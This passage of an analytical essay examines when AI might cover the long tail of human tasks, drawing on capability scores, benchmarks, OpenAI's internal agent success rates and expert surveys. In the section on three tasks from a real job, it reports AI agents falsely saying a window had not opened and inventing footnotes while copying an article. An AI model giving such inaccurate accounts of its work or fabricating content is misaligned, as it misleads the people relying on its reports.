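| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
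| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

At this pace the total would reach 100 in about early 2029. AI seemed to lack reasoning and hearing in 2023, and two years later GPT-5 had most of both. But storage, retrieval and speed did not improve at all, so these domains have no upward trend to extrapolate.

AI's weakest domain is long-term memory storage, which includes remembering the name of someone introduced yesterday and laying out a balance sheet to a standard the office discussed earlier in the week. Much ordinary work depends on this kind of memory, and so do many tasks in the tail. Long-term memory also fits Erdil's criteria for a skill that evolution has perfected, since an animal that forgot where it had found water would soon die.

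Developers can partly compensate by putting an entire project's documents into the model's context window (the text it can consider at one time) or by giving it a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make systems look more general than they are. Very long contexts take a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and the researchers think they fail for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated background.

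Adding up the scores can also hide such a gap. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average with measures that penalise uneven profiles. One such measure, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind framework that scores AI on ten faculties without combining the scores into a total. Eight are basic: perception, generation of speech and other output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI and to a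 representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what percentage of people the AI beats in each faculty. The researchers argue that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

That definition is reasonable, but we can't use it to work out how many tasks the system would fail. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. The standard could also be more demanding than it sounds. If "lagging" means scoring below the human median, and the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would lag in none of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real proportion is higher, but probably still a minority. People cover the long tail between them by specialising, and AI systems could do the same.

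Neither framework provides a profile of a 2026 model. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues shows only GPT-4 and GPT-5, while Burnell and colleagues use three hypothetical systems. Some evidence on learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments in which the player has to work out what to do. The test takes into account whether the player finishes and how many actions they need. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the human baseline. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Much of the remaining difficulty was probably keeping track of what had already happened, and managing context differently was a sufficient workaround in these games.

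Being able to learn a game in one session doesn't mean a model can remember a colleague's preferences months later. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, says that today's models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months or build the shared context that a colleague would. This is an opinion, so it is weak evidence, but it concerns the same gap that the 2025 scores showed.

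The remedy may not require anything very new. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published in AI Frontiers, Adam Khoja, one of the researchers behind the ten-domain test, examines where GPT-5 lost points. He sorts the advances needed into ordinary engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, and shifts on the scale of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models). He expects most of the remaining gap to need only ordinary engineering. Cotra suggested in 2023 that a model could write down what it had learned and look it up later. An AI whose work is good enough covers a task whether it remembers a client's wishes or rereads them each morning.

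### Problems that grow as people solve them

Some of the difficulty may be hidden at first. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) argues that engineers discover the full extent of certain problems only by solving parts of them. A self-driving car has to stay in its lane before it can travel far enough to encounter windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to encounter fire engines. Companies whose cars had driven millions of miles without a driver then discovered that people would put traffic cones on the bonnets to confuse them, and one car drove into wet concrete.

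A forecaster who counts only the known problems can badly underestimate the work left. If engineers begin with 100 known problems, and each solution reveals *r* new ones on average, where *r* is less than 1, they will eventually have to solve 100 / (1 − *r*) problems in total.

| New problems revealed by each solution | Total to solve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 500 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 |
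| 1 or more | no end |

If each solved problem adds an average of 0.8 new ones, engineers who have dealt with all 100 original problems still have 80 left, and seem hardly any nearer the end despite their hard work.

This pattern fits self-driving well, but engineers may not have to solve each unusual case separately. A system that understands why wet concrete is a bad place to park might handle fresh tar the first time it encounters it. The more general the system, the fewer new problems each solution should reveal. Some tasks in the tail will presumably also turn out to be easier for AI than people suppose. Second Thoughts points out that almost everyone thought the American advanced-placement biology exam required substantial reasoning, until GPT-4 did well with shallow reasoning and a huge store of facts.

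The essay's own predictions have a mixed record. Its author noted that language models succeeded only at tasks that needed neither background information nor lengthy drafting and revision. The limit on drafting and revision has since weakened considerably, as the growth of METR's time horizons for software shows. The author also knew of no reason why larger models and more training data would produce long-term memory. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage two years later, which supports his view.

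### Four, thirteen and forty years

The Habryka dialogue shows how much these obstacles can matter to a forecast. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each estimated how long it would take before AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years.

Kokotajlo arrived at four years by assuming that the remaining weaknesses would shrink quickly and wouldn't hinder progress much in the meantime. He thought AI would need far less training computation than Cotra did, partly because he no longer trusted comparisons with the size of the human brain. He wasn't very worried about mistakes, since a large group of AI workers could notice their errors and recover. He also expected AI engineers to do much of the tedious work of making systems reliable, which depends on automated AI research. He could easily imagine success in 2025, but he doubled the wait, to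 2027, because things take longer than people expect.

Cotra agreed with much of this but expected weak in-context learning and erratic behaviour in unusual situations to cause many small problems, so developers would need larger models, more tinkering or both. She didn't think AI had to learn as flexibly as people do, because developers could train it directly on the work they wanted. Such a system would have an instinct for code, much as a grizzly bear has one for catching salmon. She gave a 25% chance that AI could replace nearly all remote workers within three or four years, while companies could still increase their spending rapidly. After that, she expected progress to slow as they waited for new chip factories and data centres.

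Erdil's median of forty years came mainly from doubt about forecasting AI with models based on computing power. He gave a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would think such models had captured most of what mattered. If they had, his forecast would be close to Cotra's. If they hadn't, he saw no other clear route to AI that could do everything, so he assumed the long timelines that seem appropriate for a technology nobody knows how to build. As a hypothetical example, if Cotra's forecast implied an 80% chance within 40 years, the other half of Erdil's forecast would have to imply only 20% for his overall chance to be 50%. He did expect systems with "bizarre failure modes", and mentioned reports that GPT-4 couldn't play noughts and crosses. But he had no list of tasks that would take until the 2060s, and he described his median as a matter of intuition.

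Cotra and Erdil also thought Kokotajlo had allowed too little time for unexpected delays. Erdil would generally multiply an estimate to account for them, whereas Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo replied that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, not when they extend a trend, and that nobody halves the slope of a trend in computer speeds to allow for them. This is a fair point about computing power, but it is less persuasive about the long tail of tasks, because there was no comparable graph of the share of human tasks that AI could do.

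Kokotajlo also wrote a fast scenario, which he did not intend as his median forecast. He asked the others how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if the scenario's events came true one after another.

| Events in the scenario so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular assistant works on its own in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
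| Late 2025: millions treat it as a colleague, and it keeps learning new tasks | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does practically all the work of developing AI | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil treated success at many tasks as weak evidence that AI could do the rest. An assistant that could do a large and growing number of tasks raised his estimate only to 30%. He jumped to 95% at the last stage because he took that stage to mean that AI could do nearly everything involved in running an AI company, which he couldn't imagine without AGI. He would have raised his estimate much less if AI had automated the research but people still did the rest of the company's work.

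Cotra suggested testing transfer by training an AI on platform games, adventures and visual novels, then giving it a first-person shooter, a kind of game it had never seen. Erdil said he would move substantially towards her view if an AI did this in 2025 and played decently after the equivalent of an hour's practice. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come fairly close to that test, though a year later than Erdil specified. But as Cotra cautioned, the meaning of such a result depends on how similar the training games were to the new one.

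### Erdil's case for waiting about twenty years

Erdil later cut his median from 40 years to 30, and then cut it again. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) puts full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it within ten. By then his argument depended more on money and computing power than on abilities that AI lacked.

Erdil starts with the wages of people whose jobs can be done from home, about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. Scaling this up to the world, allowing for countries with fewer such jobs, gives roughly $20 trillion. He then asks when the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, would reach that level. If it kept growing at its long-run percentage rate, it would get there in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had risen steadily by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it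 would take centuries. Erdil prefers a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He compares AI with the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000.

The time needed to reach $20 trillion depends on how sharply growth slows. Reaching it takes about seven doublings, the first of which takes about a year. If growth slows by 10% with each doubling, all seven take ten years. At 20% they take 15 years, and at 30% they take 26. Erdil writes that any allowance for a slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines, but of these three cases, only the 30% slowdown takes more than 20 years.

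He returns to Moravec's paradox in his argument about computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at work such as online research. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks at which the brain is more efficient. Automating all remote work might then require about as much computation as the workers' brains perform. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024 had the computing power of only about four million people. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, their total computing power would exceed that of all human brains in about 20 years.

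This is a reason to expect a delay in replacing people, but it doesn't limit coverage, since a single working copy would show that AI can do the tasks.

Critics made a similar objection to the compute argument, saying that companies don't have to replace every worker at once and could first run a limited number of very fast AI systems where speed is most valuable. Erdil accepts that AI workers will eventually have large advantages over people but doubts that these will matter much before AI has automated most of the economy. He also thinks automated research alone is unlikely to remove the obstacles sooner.

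Others redid the revenue calculation with different inputs. AI companies' annual revenue was about $20 billion in early 2025 and was tripling each year. If the companies keep a tenth of the value they create, they would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to account for all remote work, and they would reach that in a little over four years at the same growth rate. Erdil's estimate was seven or eight years, and much of the difference comes from which companies are counted and what share of the value they are assumed to keep. Neither calculation measures which tasks AI can do.

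## How well do tests represent the work that AI still fails at?

Benchmarks are the most direct evidence of which tasks AI can do, but they contain an unusual selection of tasks. Researchers want tests they can run automatically, quickly and often, and Epoch AI points out in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that this restricts them to tidy problems with a definite end. Someone also has to write down each problem and everything a solver needs to know. All 170 tasks in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* came from three collections of such problems, meant to capture skills in research and software engineering.

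Tests favor tasks that are easy to score. This matters because those tasks are also the easiest for developers to train on, so AI tends to be better at them than at the rest. Second Thoughts argues that this is why AI systems keep quickly approaching 100% on benchmarks.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 tasks are easy to score, and that AI succeeds 90% of the time on those and 40% of the time on the other 700. A benchmark drawn from the easily scored tasks would show a 90% success rate, while the average over all 1,000 would be 55%. If another year of training raised the two rates to 98% and 44%, the benchmark could measure almost no further progress, but the average would still be only about 60%.

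In 2025, Epoch AI gave an everyday example of what tests leave out. AI could already write a decent email in seconds, yet people were still writing their own. One researcher's recent messages included an enquiry about a possible job and a follow-up to a conversation about a project. To reply, an AI would have to know whether the researcher wanted the job and what the two people had said to each other. Someone turning these emails into benchmark tasks would put those facts in the prompt, which would remove the hard part.

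### GDPval and three tasks from a real job

OpenAI built GDPval to avoid some of these problems. It tests AI on realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. Hundreds of experts helped make it, and it probably cost millions of dollars. GPT-5.2 matched the experts shortly after GDPval was released, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better.

Epoch AI doubts that parity is good evidence about jobs, because AI's effects on the economy were still muted in February 2026. This isn't a strong argument on its own, since organisations can take years to adopt a tool that works. Epoch AI's more direct evidence is a small experiment. A researcher took three tasks from their own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI agents to do it.

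| Task | Result in early 2026 | Researcher's date for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface for an economic model with over forty parameters | A working site with missing features and badly wrong predictions | late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that it was easier to start again | late 2028 or early 2029 |
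| Copy a finished article into two publishing systems | Main text copied into one system, with invented footnotes | mid-2028 |

Copying the article takes the researcher about two hours and hardly any thought. Claude, working through a web browser, reported that a window hadn't opened when it had, and later resorted to reading the article from a series of screenshots. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

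The researcher finds writing articles easier than building the interface but expects AI to master writing later. One reason is that good writing is hard to score. Another is that AI developers have a much bigger financial incentive to work on software. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000 and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives roughly $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. Developers have even less incentive to work on tasks that only a few hundred specialists do.

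Three tasks chosen by one person are weak evidence, and developers have since released stronger models. The experiment is more useful as an example of how a model can match experts on GDPval and still fail at an ordinary office chore. Success at all three tasks wouldn't automate the job either. If Claude became better at preparing questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the staff would still have to understand the answers and think of good follow-up questions during the recording. The researcher expects it to take AI "a handful more years" to get from doing large parts of the job to doing all of it.

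### How horizons differ between fields

The trouble with copying and pasting is consistent with the short horizons METR found for operating a computer by sight. At worst, a system with a five-hour horizon for software would have a three-minute horizon for this kind of work. OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores, showed the same weakness in 2025. People completed about 73% of its tasks, typically in under two minutes, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. Those scores are old, and Epoch AI already expected rapid improvement at the time.

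In other fields, AI's horizon was far longer than in software. By 2025, models could find facts in texts that most people would need days to read. Epoch AI also cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days if measured on chess. A forecast that extended the chess trend would have been badly wrong about when computers could write a letter.

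Horizons also shrink as the required success rate rises. When the best system had a horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate, extrapolating METR's curve to 99% would have put its horizon below one minute.

### Why a project is more than its tasks

Even a perfect test of separate tasks would miss some of the difficulty of combining them. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* compares two software projects that its author helped to lead. The first was Writely, which later became Google Docs. Three friends built an early version in about four months, or roughly one person-year of work. They fixed problems as they came up and could easily keep the whole system in their heads.

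The second was Scalyr, a system for searching the records that large web applications produce. A team that grew to dozens of engineers built it over ten years, in about 100 person-years of work. Midway through, the company lost its largest customer and was struggling to find new ones. After months of discussion, the team concluded that its main advantage was handling huge amounts of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original product. The engineers then spent years extending that advantage in small, manageable steps.

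A list of Scalyr's tasks might include "write this component" and "fix that fault", but what an engineer learns along the way would be much harder to list. Someone who fixes a fault also understands the system slightly better afterwards, and twenty such small lessons might lead the team to rethink the design. If a company gives each component to a separate AI agent and then discards the agent's memory, every component could pass its tests without anyone noticing that the design is wrong.

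On METR's definition, a project like this is one very long task, because its parts aren't independent. The argument is therefore compatible with time horizons, but they would have to grow enormously. Scalyr took 100 person-years, or 200,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so Scalyr was about 12,500 times as long as the longest task METR can reliably measure. Extending the trend from a two-hour horizon in 2025, Second Thoughts estimated that horizons would reach 100 person-years around the beginning of 2035 if they double every seven months, or in the early 2030s if they double every four. It allowed perhaps a few more years to get from 50% success to full competence.

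An opposing view is that the skills needed for a month-long project, such as planning and noticing mistakes, are enough for a project of any length. Second Thoughts disagrees, because the improvised methods that worked for Writely would have been hopeless at Scalyr. This is one engineer's experience, but it is a concrete case of skills failing to carry over. A reader who works on language models replied that research projects in that field usually last three or four months and rarely more than nine. If so, AI could automate much of AI research long before it could lead a project like Scalyr. Most tasks in the long tail also take far less than 100 person-years. But people do lead projects that large, so full coverage has to include leading them.

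### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

AI companies can check how often their agents succeed at work that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had done what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, someone had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

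In November, a second *Research acceleration* report estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. The table adds three broader categories for August to October from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

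| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

Some of this spread may come from differences in task length, since checking on a training run is probably quicker than writing the code to serve a model.

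OpenAI's figures suggest that untidy research work inside an AI company looks much more like METR's software tasks than like the short written office tasks in the MIT survey. The log-odds of success rose by about 1.8 a year on the shorter tasks and 2.2 on the longer ones, which is at least four times as fast as in the survey and about as fast as on METR's tests if horizons double every four months. Success also fell steeply with task length. In October, the log-odds fell by about 1.5 for each tenfold increase in length, compared with 0.27 in the survey. If the log-odds of success at writing serving code rose by 1.8 a year, the success rate would go from 25% to 79% in about 16 months.

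The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a much less favourable conclusion. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He read the Google figure from a chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data showed to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

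METR's tests give much longer times. The longest 80% horizon on Naam's copy of METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For newer models, he uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The rule predicts that METR would find horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, 33 and 41 times his figures for those companies, but nobody has measured them. The four hours that METR did measure is about 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google.

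Part of even the smaller gap could come from how researchers count human time. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume their own experienced staff, a tenfold correction would reduce his ratios from 33 and 41 to about three and four. Vague requests and awkward software could easily account for a gap that small.

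### Real work is a biased sample too

Benchmark designers remove tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may well ask for one by accident. Suppose that 15% of requests are impossible because the instructions are contradictory or a tool is broken. Even a perfect agent would then succeed only 85% of the time. An agent would have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. Faulty requests therefore distort an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one.

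People fail at some tasks too. Those METR timed succeeded at nearly all of its four-second tasks but only about half of its one-hour tasks. Many of their failures came from boredom, missing expertise or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early, so these success rates aren't a fair measure of human ability. Neither company's figures include a human success rate on the same requests, so it is hard to know how far 46% falls short of what a good colleague working alone would achieve.

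What researchers choose to delegate could bias the figures in either direction. If they trust an agent more, they may give it harder or vaguer work, which would lower its success rate. They may also learn which requests it handles well and stop making the others, which would raise it. OpenAI warned that changes in delegation might explain some of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). In the same report, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the company's latest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, so an agent can evidently be very useful while failing at most of the longer tasks it tries.

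Even records of real work contain relatively little of the tail, and some of the hardest work is missing from these figures entirely. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents produced in the first eight months of 2026. OpenAI's September analysis also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are presumably often hard to judge.

### Is the gap growing?

A constant gap between tests and real work would delay full coverage without preventing it. If the gap is 33-fold, horizons in real work would need about five doublings to reach the current level on tests, which would take 20 months if they double every four months or about three years if they double every seven. A growing gap would be more serious. If horizons doubled every four months on tests but every eight months in real work, a 33-fold gap would become 264-fold in two years.

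Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The calculation below is a rough check based on OpenAI's published percentages. It treats the two length bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, then fits a logistic curve of the kind METR uses. The second row repeats the calculation assuming that 15% of requests were impossible.

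| | 50% horizon, March → October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March → October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 51 minutes → 2.2 hours | 5 months | 13 → 16 minutes | 19 months |
| If 15% of requests were impossible | 65 minutes → 3.5 hours | 4 months | 17 → 33 minutes | 7 months |

At 50% success, OpenAI's agents kept up, or nearly kept up, with METR's recent doubling time of about four months, so the gap was roughly constant. At 80% they fell behind in both rows, which supports Naam. But the size of the shortfall depends heavily on how many requests were impossible, and nobody has published that number. The 80% horizons also lie far outside the two bands, and rounding in the published percentages could move them by several minutes. Naam's estimate for October is 16 minutes even after his adjustment, so agents may do worse on short tasks than this curve implies.

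The 80% horizon is the more relevant one for the long tail, because a person still needs to check every result on a task that AI completes half the time. Seven months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but they suggest that agents have improved faster at attempting long tasks than at completing short ones reliably.

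## What have surveys of experts asked, and what dates did they get?

Tests and work records cover so little of the long tail that many forecasters have instead asked experts when AI will be able to do everything. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In the latest round, their combined forecast gave an even chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and every occupation by 2098. The two milestones sound almost identical, so neither date is much use without an explanation for the 56-year gap.

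### How a survey produces a date

AI Impacts uses two question formats, neither of which requires participants to name a single year. In the "fixed-probabilities" format, participants say how many years it will take before a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the "fixed-years" format, they give the chance that it will happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Each participant sees only one format throughout the survey.

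Either way, each participant supplies three points on a graph of probability against time. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points. They then average the curves year by year and publish as their date the year when the average reaches 50%.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a participant's answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that one participant in the 2023 survey gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but their fitted curve gave 99.98%. The combined forecast barely changed when he used curves that match every answer exactly.

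Averaging has a larger effect. Suppose six of ten researchers give a 2% chance that all occupations will be automatable by 2060, and the other four give 90%. The average is 37%, although most of the group thinks it almost impossible. Adamczewski found a similar pattern in the real answers about occupations. A minority with high estimates pulled up the averages for 2040 and 2060, while answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and 100%. In his recalculation of the published method, the average reached 50% in 2110 but didn't reach 80% until 2843, because some participants kept giving very low chances. He preferred taking the median probability in each year and combining tasks and occupations into one forecast. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, though he had little confidence that the median is better than the mean.

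The format of the question also affects the dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the wait for an even chance of AI doing every task was 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 in the fixed-years format. The fixed-years format has produced later dates in every round the paper examined. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The 2023 survey's headline date of 2047 therefore combines dates of about 2040 and 2057.

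### The four AI Impacts surveys

| Answers collected | Researchers | Response rate | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 results appear in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates and response rate in the table come from an account in Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site.

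Some sources give slightly different dates for the earlier rounds. *2022 AI expert survey results* gives 2059 for every task. Small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved that date to 2060, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Adamczewski's date for every occupation is 2110 rather than the published 2116 because he recalculated the 2023 forecast. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years for every occupation, which would mean 2116. The 2136 in the table comes from the averaged curves.

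The date for every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Over the same two periods, the date for every occupation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. If a little over a year of news can change the forecasts that much, the experts probably didn't have a firm idea of which tasks remained or how hard they were.

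AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so the participants hadn't seen any of the models released in the 21 months between.

The researchers also disagree widely, which a single date doesn't show. In 2023, the middle 70% of answers put a 50% chance of AI doing every task between 7 and 50 years away. That range is far wider than the change between survey rounds. Yet when AI Impacts asked participants how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this date, only 10% answered "a lot".

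### Why would jobs take so much longer than tasks?

AI Impacts calls the "every task" milestone high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It calls the "every occupation" milestone full automation of labour (FAOL), which is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both milestones, AI Impacts asks participants to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

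In all four rounds, the forecast date for machines being able to do every job was more than 50 years later than the date for every task. Since jobs consist of tasks, the two dates should be the same or close. The gap narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56 years in 2024, but the expected wait for jobs grew from 2.7 times the wait for tasks in 2016 to about four times in 2024.

The gap isn't a product of the curves or the averaging. It is already present in the raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulated. These are the medians:

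| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The gap appears in both formats, so the format can't be the cause either. The participants didn't contradict themselves, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people. It assigned people to the questions at random, so the groups should have been similar.

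Only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those who expected a war or a collapse in research funding might have given later dates for occupations. But on average, participants put the chance at 55% for every task within 40 years and 25% for every occupation within 50. If the two milestones were the same event, participants would have had to think major disruption more likely than not. Some may have thought so, but it is hard to believe that a whole field did on average.

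Another possible explanation comes from Grace and colleagues, who suspect from testing the questions that some people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". If so, the earlier date is roughly a forecast for cognitive tasks, while the later one also covers physical work done by robots. AI Impacts asked the occupations group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, and the answers count against this explanation. The most common were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts, sport and media (39). Apart from parts of healthcare and sport, this is mostly thinking work. It is also the work that AI researchers know best, and people may notice hidden difficulties more easily in their own jobs than in a plumber's.

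Participants may also have ignored the instruction to consider only what is feasible. This is evidently an easy mistake to make, since Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the question rules this out. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi considers the possibility that people expect somebody to bar AI from at least one job. For anyone who read the question that way, a single protected occupation would delay the milestone indefinitely.

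The order of the questions could also have had a large effect. People asked about tasks went straight to the general question, while people asked about occupations started by giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named one of the last jobs they expected to be automated and gave a date for it. Their final date, for all occupations, could hardly be earlier than the date for that last job. Three of the four listed jobs also involve handling things or meeting people, so the list may have made respondents think of physical work.

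Survey respondents are less likely to overlook the long tail when a question names a particular job. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and each has a 99.9% chance of being automatable by 2060. If the chances are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all 1,000 will be automatable by then. At 99% each, that chance falls almost to zero. Progress in AI tends to help with many tasks at once, so the true chances aren't independent and the effect is smaller. Even so, someone who imagines a typical task will give an earlier date than someone who imagines the one that is hardest to automate.

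The forecasts for individual tasks suggest that respondents did not fully consider how much "every task" includes. In the 2023 survey, the expected wait was 17 years for wiring a new house, 19 for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, 22 for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 24 for every task. The forecast for every task is only two years later than the one for mathematics, even though it covers everything else people do, including tasks nobody thought to list.

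The gap was stable across four repeats of the same questionnaire, but its cause is unclear. It could come from question order, a misreading of "feasible" or real doubt about the last few jobs, and the surveys can't separate these because everyone who gave a date for all occupations had answered the questions in the same order. AI Impacts could test for the effect of order by asking a random half of respondents the general question first, and for the effect of physical work by asking about remote jobs only.

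This matters because Adamczewski found that the date for tasks gets far more attention than the date for occupations. The post on the 2022 results openly left occupations out of its headline figure. Readers who see only the tasks date don't learn that the people who had thought about particular jobs gave later dates. But the occupations date moved by 48 years between consecutive surveys, so it is too unstable to be a good estimate of when AI will cover the long tail.

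### How much does the last one per cent add?

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked about the tail more directly, by varying the percentage of tasks that AI has to cover. In 2018 they surveyed people at three AI conferences about all the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median participant thought AI could already automate about a fifth of them, and expected the share to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecast for an even chance of automating 90% of tasks was 25 years, and for 99% it was 50 years.

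Going from 90% to 99% therefore took as long as getting to 90% from the start. The slowdown is mild on the log-odds scale, where coverage rises by 0.16 a year between 40% and 60%, 0.12 between 60% and 90%, and 0.10 between 90% and 99%. If the last rate continued, coverage would reach 99.9% about 24 years after reaching 99%, in the early 2090s. The participants didn't give a date for 99.9%, but this rough extrapolation falls between the AI Impacts date for every task and the one for every occupation in all four rounds.

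Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers in 2019 when machines would do more than 90% of the economically relevant tasks in O\*NET better than the median person paid to do them. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about most human professions. The table lists both with the first AI Impacts round, the round closest to them in method and period.

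| Survey | Asked in | What AI must be able to do | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | most professions | 2040–2050 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | over 90% of O\*NET tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | every task | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | every occupation | 2136 |

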